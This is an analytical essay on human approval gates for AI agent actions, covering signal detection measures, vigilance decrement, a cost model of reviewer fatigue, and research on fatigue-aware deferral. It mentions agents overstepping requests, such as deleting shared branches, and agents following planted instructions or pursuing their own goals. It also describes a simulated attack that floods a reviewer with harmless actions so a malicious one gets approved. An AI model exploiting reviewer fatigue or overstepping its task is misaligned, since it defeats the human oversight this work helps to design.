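# Vigilance decrement, alarm fatigue and the price of human review of AI actions

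## What an approval gate is and how a reviewer's accuracy is measured

An approval gate is a point where an AI system stops and a person must approve or refuse its next action. Gates are common in AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands and changing files. Each gate takes some of the reviewer's time and adds an item to their load, which can cause them to miss errors. Estimating the expected loss from those additional missed errors requires a way to measure the reviewer's accuracy.

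Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has an approval gate. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the agent is about to run a project's tests in Manual mode, the programmer sees a prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes, yes with no further questions about this command, yes with a switch to "auto mode", or no. Auto mode hands later actions to an automated check (a model or rule that allows or blocks an action without asking a person). Answering no stops the agent unless the programmer adds a comment, in which case the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working.

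Running the tests is nearly always harmless, so refusing permission is usually a mistake, though a minor one. Wrongly approving an action can do far more harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer who approved that command could have destroyed other people's work.

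A bad action is one that the user would not have wanted if they had fully known its effects. The text of the command alone doesn't determine whether an action is bad, because the same deletion is fine if the user did mean the server. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: the agent oversteps what the user asked for, misjudges how much an action will affect, follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursues a goal of its own. The reviewer has to catch all four at the same approval prompt.

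### Counting the errors

The hit rate is the share of bad actions the reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate, also known as the false alarm rate in research on detection tasks, is the share of good actions the reviewer refuses. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of reviewed actions that are bad. In the invented example below, two reviewers see the same 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad, a base rate of 2%.

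| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 18 | 1 |
| Bad actions approved | 2 | 19 |
| Good actions refused | 12 | 29 |
| Good actions approved | 968 | 951 |
| **Approval rate** | 97% | 97% |
| **Hit rate** | 90% | 5% |
| **False refusal rate** | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Both approve 970 requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and that figure fits either column equally well. The arithmetic explains why. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false refusal rate, then

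share of requests refused = b × H + (1 − b) × F.

The approval rate gives only the left side of the equation and leaves three unknowns on the right. Even if b were known to be 2%, 30 refusals in 1,000 requests would be consistent with any hit rate H from 0 to 100%, with the false refusal rate falling only from 3.1% to 1.0% as H rose. But b is rarely known. A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer if 3% of requests were bad, but it would mean at least 29 needless refusals per 1,000 requests if only one in 1,000 were bad.

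The share of correct decisions is no better as a measure. A person who approved all 1,000 actions without reading them would get 98% right, which is more than the careless reviewer's 95.2% and almost as much as the careful reviewer's 98.6%.

The base rate also depends on which actions reach the gate. Claude Code runs read-only commands without asking, and each time a user chooses "don't ask again", another command no longer needs approval. If 500 of the 980 good requests skipped the gate this way, the base rate at the gate would double to 4%, even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed. Base rates from two gates are therefore hard to compare unless both gates exempt the same kinds of action.

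### Discrimination and criterion

A hit rate can fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling bad actions from good ones, or because the reviewer now wants more evidence before refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, distinguishes these two causes. In the theory, each request gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. Bad actions look more dangerous on average, but the groups overlap because some harmless commands look alarming and some destructive ones look routine. The reviewer refuses a request when the impression passes a certain level, called the criterion. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions from bad and good actions, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the reviewer cannot tell them apart.

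Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. The criterion c is 0 when it lies halfway between the two averages. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving. (Detection papers call reporting a target a "yes" response. At a gate the matching act is pressing "No", which is easy to get backwards.)

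A reviewer might start the morning with a hit rate of 84% and a false refusal rate of 2.3%, then have a hit rate of 50% by the afternoon. The table gives two explanations and the approval rate each would produce at a base rate of 2%.

| | Hit rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Afternoon, if discrimination fell | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 83% |
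| Afternoon, if the criterion rose | 50% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 99% |

The hit rate is the same in both afternoons, but the cause can be identified from the false refusals. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) state as a general rule that false alarms rise when discrimination drops and fall when the criterion goes up. They add that the rule fails when false alarms start near zero, because they then have little room to fall. Many gates will have false refusal rates that low. Over 100 good requests, a rate of 2.3% gives about two false refusals and a rate of 0.1% gives about none, a difference that could arise by chance.

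A third possibility, which the two measures handle badly, is that the reviewer stops reading some requests. Suppose the morning reviewer reads only six requests in ten, with the same skill and criterion as before, and approves the others unread. The hit rate again drops to about 50% and the false refusal rate to 1.4%. The formulas then give d′ = 2.2 and c = 1.1, as if both had changed, though neither has for the requests that the reviewer reads. These measures alone are therefore not enough to determine why the reviewer's answers changed.

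The formulas also assume that impressions from good and bad actions follow normal curves of equal width. If either assumption fails, d′ shifts with the criterion, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. It seems a poor fit for approval gates, where bad actions range from blatant to well hidden. Separating d′ from the criterion is still useful because they call for different remedies. Telling reviewers to refuse more readily lowers the criterion, but it doesn't help a reviewer who cannot see what is wrong with a command. That reviewer needs a clearer prompt or more knowledge of the project.

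Lowering the criterion can also block many more good actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two pairs of rates with the same d′ of 2: hits of 84% with false alarms of 16%, and hits of 98% with false alarms of 50%. At the gate with 20 bad requests in 1,000, moving from the first pair to the second would catch about three more bad actions and refuse some 330 more good ones. Reviewing in two passes can reduce this trade-off. Stanislaw and Todorov report that doctors who disagreed about the same X-ray were found to differ partly in their criteria, and that radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion first and re-examine the positive ones with a high one.

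### Four causes that go by the name of fatigue

Programmers use the term "approval fatigue" when people pay less and less attention to the AI actions they approve after many requests. The term covers at least four different causes. They can act at the same time, but a break should affect the reviewer differently depending on the cause.

The most familiar explanation for a falling hit rate is time on task. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare targets the longer they monitor for them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure to keep attention on one chosen thing, and distinguishes it from sleepiness and low arousal, though these affect it. If time on task lowers the hit rate at a gate, a break should restore most of the loss, and the rate should start to fall again once the reviewer returns.

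Rarity works differently, because a reviewer who almost never sees a bad action comes to expect good ones and raises the criterion. This is sensible up to a point. To make the fewest errors overall, a reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is more than (1 − b)/b times as likely with a bad action as with a good one, where b is the base rate of bad actions. At a base rate of 2%, that ratio is 49. The required ratio also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed bad action does 49 times as much harm as a needless refusal, it drops to 1. A break should make no difference, since bad actions are just as rare afterwards. The hit rate should rise if bad actions become more common or seem to. Seeded tests (harmless items made to look bad) might make them seem more common.

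A history of useless requests is easy to confuse with the rarity of bad ones, because gates with few bad requests also tend to produce pointless ones. Two gates could have the same base rate of 2%, but at one the good requests are real decisions, such as whether to put a new version of a website live, and at the other they are all routine commands like `npm test`. Only reviewers at the second gate learn from its record that the prompt is not worth reading. A break would not erase what they have learned, so their hit rate should stay low until useful requests have been common for some time.

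Habituation is a weakening of the response to something met repeatedly. It can build within a session, and some of its effects can last for days or weeks. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the brain compares each warning with a mental model of earlier ones, and if they match, attention drops without the person noticing. The paper distinguishes this from habit, a learned sequence of acts that a cue sets off. Both could occur at an approval gate, where a reviewer might stop taking in the text because of habituation and press Enter out of habit.

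The stored picture fades during a rest, so Vance and colleagues expect a partial recovery after a day without warnings, and a smaller one each day as the picture grows stronger. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* makes a similar prediction from a model in which the effect of recent exposures wears off with time, but a second effect returns whenever the person is back in the same surroundings. A weekend off should therefore help somewhat, but returning to the same screen on Monday should undo part of the benefit. Changing how the prompt looks should also help, though less so when a history of useless requests has made the reviewer distrust the gate whatever it looks like.

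A single break cannot distinguish among all four explanations. If the hit rate recovers after fifteen minutes, the earlier decline could reflect time on task or the short-lived part of habituation. Comparing the first half hour of each day over several weeks is more informative, because time on task alone would not make performance in that half hour worsen from day to day. If a break changes nothing, rarity and a bad history both remain possible, and only changing the stream of requests can distinguish them.

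### Watching, answering and approving

Most of what researchers know about falling accuracy comes from studying people who watch for signals or answer alarms. Approving requests is a different job, which limits how well any of those numbers apply to it.

A person watching a radar screen has to notice a target without being told that it has appeared. Most of the time the correct response is to do nothing, which is also what the watcher does when missing a target. Hemmerich and colleagues reserve the word "vigilance" for this kind of low-intensity watch, like driving on an empty highway, and use "sustained attention" for work that needs constant active processing, like driving in a city at rush hour. Reviewing at a gate that sends a request every minute may be closer to sustained attention.

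A person responding to an alarm does not have to search for a problem, because a device has already judged that something may be wrong and signals when to look. The person must decide whether to believe the alarm and how fast to act. Alarm fatigue is when people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or less often. The base rate here is the share of alarms that are genuine. Events the device fails to detect are not counted when measuring the person's responses.

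An approval request also arrives at a definite moment, but it appears because the action belongs to a type that needs permission, not because anything seems wrong. Work stops until the reviewer answers, so a harmful action can go ahead only if someone approves it. If the reviewer is absent, the action waits, whereas leaving a radar screen unwatched is dangerous. The risk at a gate comes from a reviewer who is present and in a hurry. On-screen drug warnings in hospitals fall between alarms and approval requests, since they warn of a danger but often interrupt a doctor who wants to get on with a prescription.

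The reviewer often has a stake in the decision too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Each refusal delays the reviewer's own work, a problem that a radar operator does not have.

The evidence is also harder to reach than a radar echo, which is on the screen even when it is faint. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a reviewer judging a command must assess it as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. Even `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under that name, and the agent may have edited that file earlier. A fresh, attentive reviewer who lacks this context can miss a bad action, so the hit rate at a gate may be low even before it starts to decline.

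*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, and one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. Moving reviewers from in the loop to on the loop saves them many prompts, but it changes their task from approving back to watching. No prompt then marks the moment when something goes wrong, and the agent keeps working if they fail to notice.

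## Adding lost accuracy to the price of review

The usual way to price human review is to add up the reviewer's time. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a costing for the European Commission, assumes that overseeing an AI system takes a tenth of an experienced data scientist's working hours, plus software upgrades and extensive staff training. That price is the same whether the data scientist checks ten of the system's decisions a day or a thousand. Mathematical models of when an AI system should ask a person for help often ignore the effect of workload on reviewers too. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), for example, assumes reviewers make no mistakes however long the queue, and leaves the possibility that a backlog lowers their accuracy to future research.

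The price of one more request should also include the errors it causes a reviewer to miss, and we can use a little calculus to work out how much they add.

### The net value of n reviews

Suppose a reviewer gets n requests a day, and any action that doesn't go to the reviewer simply runs. The value of the gate depends on these quantities:

- p, the base rate of bad actions
- L, the loss from a bad action that runs
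- h(n), the hit rate of a reviewer who gets n requests a day (its graph is the accuracy curve)
- f, the false refusal rate, and K, the cost of refusing a good action
- t, the minutes per review, and w, the reviewer's wage per minute

The net value of a day's reviews is then

V(n) = n·p·L·h(n) − n·(1 − p)·f·K − n·t·w.

Of the n requests, n·p are bad. The reviewer stops a share h(n) of them and saves L each time. Wrong refusals and the reviewer's time come off that. To find out what one more request adds, differentiate with respect to n:

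V′(n) = p·L·h(n) + p·L·n·h′(n) − (1 − p)·f·K − t·w.

Here h′(n) is how much the hit rate changes when the reviewer gets one more request a day. If load lowers accuracy, h′(n) is negative, so the accuracy cost, −p·L·n·h′(n), is positive. Basing the price on minutes alone sets h′(n) to zero and leaves this cost out.

The accuracy cost is easy to underestimate because the drop in hit rate is multiplied by n. Suppose p·L is $20 and the reviewer handles 200 requests a day. If one more request lowers the hit rate by a tenth of a percentage point, nobody will notice the drop, but it applies to all 200 requests and costs $4 a day.

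The formula assumes a fixed false refusal rate. If that rate also changes with load, the derivative has another term, −(1 − p)·K·n·f′(n). This term usually offsets some of the loss if load has raised the reviewer's criterion, and adds to the loss if load has lowered discrimination.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical review gate, 1% of actions are bad, each bad action that runs costs $2,000, each review costs $1 of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer never refuses a good action. The hit rate starts near 90% and falls by half a percentage point for each daily request, so at n requests a day it is h(n) = 0.9 − 0.005n. The net daily value of review, in dollars, is V(n) = n(20h(n) − 1) = 17n − 0.1n².

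| Requests per day | Hit rate | Bad actions caught in 100 days | Value of one more review at that hit rate | Accuracy cost of one more review | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | $16.00 | $2.00 | $300 |
| 50 | 65% | 32.5 | $13.00 | $5.00 | $600 |
| 85 | 47.5% | 40.4 | $9.50 | $8.50 | $722.50 |
| 90 | 45% | 40.5 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $720 |
| 120 | 30% | 36 | $6.00 | $12.00 | $600 |
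| 170 | 5% | 8.5 | $1.00 | $17.00 | $0 |

The best volume is 85 requests a day. At that point, one more review would catch $9.50 worth of errors at the current hit rate, but it would take $1 of the reviewer's time and lower accuracy enough to miss $8.50 worth of errors in the other reviews. The number of errors caught peaks slightly later, at 90 requests, because that count ignores the reviewer's wages. Beyond 170 requests, review costs more than the errors it catches are worth.

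Someone who counted only the reviewer's minutes would assume a hit rate of 90% at any volume. Each review would seem to return $18 for a cost of $1, so they would send the reviewer every request. At 120 requests a day, they would expect a net value of $2,040 but get $600.

Measuring the hit rate at the current volume only partly solves the problem, because it gives the average return on a review, not the return on one more. At 120 requests the measured rate would be 30%, and the average review would return $6 for $1. But one more request would lose $7, and cutting the load to 85 would gain $122.50 a day.

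In this example, higher stakes hardly justify reviewing more, because a larger L raises the accuracy cost as much as it raises the value of a catch. At a loss of $20,000 per bad action, the best volume is still just under 90. Lower stakes have a larger effect, and at $200 the best volume drops to 40 because the reviewer's time is then a large part of the cost.

### When more review catches less

The peak at 90 depends on a further assumption, because a falling hit rate alone does not mean that extra reviews reduce the number of errors caught.

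Suppose accuracy depends only on an action's position in the queue, and write g(k) for the hit rate on the kth request of the day. If all actions are equally risky, the expected number of bad actions caught is

p × [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n)].

Another request adds p × g(n + 1), which can be tiny but never negative. The average hit rate falls as the reviewer tires, but a new review can't change the results of earlier ones. This case still has an accuracy cost, equal to the gap between the average hit rate and the hit rate on the last request, multiplied by p·L. That cost can cancel out the value of a late review but can't exceed it.

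A request's position in the queue therefore can't by itself explain the straight line in the worked example. Beyond 90 requests, that line would require a negative hit rate on the last requests, which is impossible. The total number of bad actions caught can fall only if the extra requests make the reviewer less likely to catch bad actions elsewhere in the queue.

That can happen when low-risk actions push risky ones later in the queue. Suppose a reviewer's hit rate is 90% minus half a percentage point for each place in the queue, and the reviewer gets 20 risky actions a day, each with a 5% chance of being bad. Over 100 days, the reviewer catches about 85 of 100 bad actions. Then the gate starts sending 80 routine actions a day as well, mixed in at random, of which one in 2,000 is bad. This adds four bad actions over 100 days, but the reviewer catches only about 67 of the 104. If the risky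 actions always came first, the reviewer would catch about 87, slightly more than before. The reviewer can't sort the queue this way if the agent stops at each action and waits for an answer.

The total can also fall if a higher volume lowers accuracy on every request. For small changes, this happens when the hit rate drops by a larger percentage than the volume rises. For larger changes, it happens when n·h(n), the volume times the hit rate at that volume, is lower than before. Going from 50 requests a day to 60 lowers the total only if the hit rate drops by more than a sixth, for instance from 72% to below 60%.

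### Why volume might lower accuracy on everything

A reviewer who can see a long queue has a reason to hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI output while other tasks wait. The average wait grows in proportion to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor is 1 at half capacity and 9 at 90%, so when the team is busy, a minute of checking costs far more than a minute's wage because it delays everything behind it. They conclude that a rational reviewer would check only the riskier items and spend less time even on those. They derive this mathematically, without observing reviewers, and the result doesn't depend on reviewers getting tired.

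Their formula for the benefit of checking implies a hit rate of

h = (1 − m)(1 − e^(−κr)),

where r is the time spent on an item, κ is the reviewer's skill at checking and m is the share of errors that no amount of checking would reveal. The early minutes find the most. This has a surprising consequence: if a reviewer splits a fixed hour among more and more requests, the hit rate falls on every one, but the total caught keeps rising.

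The result changes if the reviewer also needs time before checking each request, for instance to recall what the agent was doing. Suppose this takes 30 seconds, κ is 1 per minute, m is zero and 1% of requests are bad. At 20 requests an hour, the reviewer catches about 18 bad actions in 100 hours. The total peaks at about 25, near 45 requests an hour, and falls back to about 18 at 80 requests an hour. At 120 requests an hour, this preparation takes up all the reviewer's time, and the reviewer catches nothing.

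Economists have studied a related problem in which too many reports make each one less informative. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that report suspicious transfers to a government agency. A bank sees a signal of whether a transfer is suspicious. It can report the transfer or stay silent, but it can't tell the agency how suspicious the transfer is. The agency fines the bank if an unreported transfer turns out to be money laundering, but never fines it for a needless report. If fines are high enough, the bank protects itself by reporting everything.

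Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only suspicious transfers, about 8% of its reports concern laundering. If it reports every transfer, 1% do. In Takáts's model, the agency investigates each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. Selective reporting therefore catches about seven and a half times as much laundering as reporting everything, for the same total amount of investigation. Reporting everything catches the same amount of laundering as reporting nothing, but the bank also has to pay for the monitoring and paperwork.

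The investigators in this model never tire, so rest would not help them. The problem is that every report dilutes the value of the others. A gate that requires review of every action has the same defect, because the reviewer can't infer anything about an action's risk from the request. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee charges the sender for the dilution, as adding lost accuracy to the price of review would.

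The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts points out that reports from US banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones, so pressure to report more does not always dilute the reports.

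### A simulated gate with a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to approval gates for AI agents. Turan listed 125 actions a coding agent might take and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to classify. Some hid a destructive command in encoded text, and others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the programmer can easily restore.

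An automated check gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that scored below a threshold ran, and the others went to a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then its hit rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. For each of three values of C, Turan varied the threshold, which changed the share of actions that went to the reviewer. An action counted as dangerous if its label was "approval" or "blocked".

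| Reviews before accuracy starts to fall (C) | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. Accuracy in this simulation depends only on an action's position in the review sequence and never drops below 20%, so if all actions were equally risky, every extra review would have caught something. More review caught less because lowering the threshold added mostly safe-looking actions, which pushed dangerous ones later in the sequence, where the reviewer was no longer reliable.

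The order of the queue therefore matters a lot. The formula implies that, with C at 10, about 61% of the dangerous actions would run under full review if they were spread evenly among the 125. Turan's figure is 69%, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late. A different order could also change the best share.

Turan is clear that this is a simulation and that the decline follows from the assumed formula. The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything, since a real one may lack the context. If the reviewer caught half as much at every point in the queue, the best share would stay the same, but the benefit of choosing it would halve. With C at 25, 71% of dangerous actions would run at the best share, compared with about 78% under full review. If the reviewer instead started at 50% and declined slowly, there would be less accuracy to protect, so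 the best share would be higher.

The set of actions also differs from ordinary work. Turan's own labels class two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, including some that a careful reviewer might rightly approve. When three language models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement on the 125 actions was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The simulation shows that reviewing only some actions can be optimal, but its percentages can't be used to set the threshold for a real gate.

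Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. With C at 25 and a check that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the check sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded until the attacker had added about 100. By 250, the success rate had reached the same ceiling of about 80% as under the stricter check. This assumes the more lenient check still sends the malicious action to the reviewer, which a well-disguised action might avoid.

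### Systems that ration a reviewer's attention

Turan took both main ideas from research on "learning to defer", in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of that research treats the person's accuracy as fixed.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases the person has already handled. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. In the experiments on everyday photographs, the simulated person's accuracy peaked at 80–100% after 5 to 20 images and eventually fell towards 40–50%. Training rewards FALCON for correct answers over a whole session, so it has to weigh each hand-off against the errors that the extra load will cause later.

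Accounting for fatigue improved accuracy more when the expert tired faster. Zhang and colleagues scored each system by its average accuracy over every split of the work between program and person. When they trained the systems on the pattern of decline used in the test, FALCON, which accounts for fatigue, scored 79.6 with a steady expert, against 78.8 for the best system that did not account for fatigue. With normal fatigue the scores were 76.9 and 73.1, and with rapid fatigue they were 72.4 and 67.4.

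These people were all simulated. Each case tired them by the same amount, and they never recovered during a session. Zhang and colleagues also ran one test with a real decline, taken from an earlier study of mammogram reading in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If that fall is treated as a steady decline by position and p·L is $20, as in the worked example, the price formula gives an accuracy cost of about $1.20 for the hundredth review. This is slightly more than the $1 of time, but the review still catches about $13 worth of errors, so stopping there would be a mistake. Accuracy fell much faster on the invented curve, so its best volume was only 85.

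The other idea is to combine a limit on each person's workload with unequal costs for different errors. It comes from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). Their system, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts between a program and nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, missing a fraudulent bank application costs about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest one. Each analyst can take a fixed number of alerts per batch, and DeCCaF looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost. This lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average across the scenarios tested.

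In DeCCaF, each analyst can review a fixed number of alerts and is as accurate on the last as on the first. The limit still forces a trade-off, since an analyst who has reached it can take another alert only by giving one up. But the model can't be used to work out where the limit should be, because that depends on how fast accuracy falls as an analyst reviews more alerts.

Turan and Zhang and colleagues chose the shape of the decline in advance. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) had a program learn it from each person's record. Among people who labeled small photographs, they found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. In simulations based on three labelers' accuracy curves, a system that tracked the changes raised the combined accuracy of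 person and program from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the labelers' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Such a system needs to find out whether the person's earlier decisions were right. That is simple with photographs of known objects, but at an approval gate the harm from a wrong approval may take weeks to appear, and no one may trace it to the approval. The system may not need constant feedback, though. When Mou and colleagues withheld it after training, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points, because it had already learned the usual course of the decline. Measuring a reviewer's accuracy curve once could therefore bring most of the benefit, as long as the reviewer's accuracy continues to follow that curve.

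## Laboratory evidence on accuracy over time

Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how accuracy changes over long watches, mostly by having people watch a display for rare targets. The models in the previous section had to assume an accuracy curve, but these experiments provide measured ones.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols searching for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more submarines they missed, even though they were well trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

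Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the clock test, which See describes in *Vigilance* (2014). A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around a blank clock face once a second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches, and the person watching had to press a key when they saw this double jump. The session lasted two hours. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. At either rate, double jumps made up at most 1% of the pointer's movements.

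Detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour, the National Academies report, and then more slowly for the rest of the session.

Mackworth also tried several ways of interrupting the watch. When people watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour, their performance recovered fully, according to Shalev. Another group had to listen for a telephone message while watching. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but when it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, their detections rose sharply. A third group had a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

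*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, summarizes his findings slightly differently. It reports that a phone call, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect. The phone message was itself a form of urging, so the two accounts agree only if the interruption helped and the encouragement didn't, which a phone call with a neutral message would have shown.

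Recent work has again found that feedback helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did a monitoring task of 900 trials over 18 minutes. Those who received periodic feedback maintained their hit rate. Their discrimination fell by 0.40 standard deviations between the first and last blocks, compared with 1.09 for those without feedback. Someone running an approval gate rarely knows the right answers needed to give such feedback.

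### How fast accuracy falls

The best-known estimate of how quickly accuracy falls comes from *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972), which pooled 37 studies of people watching for a simple visual signal. The hit rate fell by ten percentage points on average, with half of the loss coming within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35.

Results varied widely around the average. Many experiments found much larger losses, and about as many found losses below ten points. The hit rate appeared to level off near 70% when people started by detecting 90–99% of signals, and it didn't fall when they started at 30–39%.

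The starting points are also uncertain. Few of the studies had properly tested how well people detected the signal when fresh, so Teichner used the highest hit rate reported in the first 30 minutes. Choosing the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the starting level, so some decline would appear even if accuracy were steady. But many studies reported results only in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides part of the steep early fall. Nobody can tell from the pooled data which error is larger.

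Some of the larger losses may have been due more to tired eyes than to attention. They came mainly from tasks that made people follow a moving pointer, look at one position after another or cope with flashing lights. Teichner left the worst case, a continuously sweeping clock hand, out of the average. Reading a prompt causes less of this kind of eye strain.

Performance can drop well before half an hour. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which images appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds, and people have to spot the 10% that last 1,120 milliseconds. Their performance drops within three minutes.

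More complex tasks sometimes show less decline. The National Academies describe experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. Jerison, by contrast, found that monitoring three displays instead of one made the decline worse, with losses from the first signal. In later experiments, making people think harder helped only up to a fairly low level of difficulty, and the decline returned above it. Practice may matter too, since Fisk and Schneider found no decline once several hundred trials had made detection automatic.

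Reviewing AI actions is closer to the complex tasks, so accuracy might fall less than in the clock test. But Adams's results show that accuracy can be low even when it stays steady over time.

### Criterion or discrimination

Two studies in 1963 used signal detection theory to find out why detections decline over time, and they reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers raised their criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that discrimination fell, so watchers became worse at telling signals from noise. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute through later experiments.

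| Experiment | Target | Pace | What changed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and Gregory (1963) | Sounds and visual signals | At most about one response a minute | Criterion rose |
| Mackworth and Taylor (1963) | A brief pause in a moving clock hand | A response every 5 seconds | d′ fell |
| Broadbent and Gregory (1965) | A slightly brighter flash | A flash every 3.5 seconds | Criterion rose |
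| Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) | One disk larger than the others in a row of six | A row every 2 seconds | Criterion rose slightly |

Neither original paper was decisive. Broadbent and Gregory's watchers didn't detect fewer targets as time went on, so the change in criterion hadn't produced the decline it was meant to explain. Mackworth and Taylor had better evidence on one point, because d′ still fell in a forced-choice version of their task, where a person's readiness to report a target can't affect the score. But most studies over the next few years found no loss of discrimination, and several of the exceptions came from Mackworth and Taylor using the same clock.

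In the 1970s, Parasuraman and Davies proposed that discrimination falls only when events come quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the watcher must compare each event with a remembered standard. This explains the last two rows of the table. Broadbent and Gregory's watchers had to remember the usual brightness to judge whether a flash was brighter, but the flashes came too slowly. Baddeley and Colquhoun's disks came fast enough, but watchers didn't need to remember a standard because they could compare each disk with its neighbors on the screen.

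Parasuraman tested the idea with sounds played either 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than the rest. Discrimination fell only in the group listening for louder tones at the faster rate. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four conditions, which is consistent with listeners adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.

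If the rule holds at approval gates, a reviewer's criterion should rise over time while their discrimination stays steady. This is because, although the reviewer has to compare each request with what they remember asking for, requests rarely arrive as often as every two seconds.

Later evidence weakened the rule. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Discrimination fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71 on a standardized scale, and it fell in slow tasks as well as fast ones. A faster pace made the loss much worse for some kinds of task but not for others.

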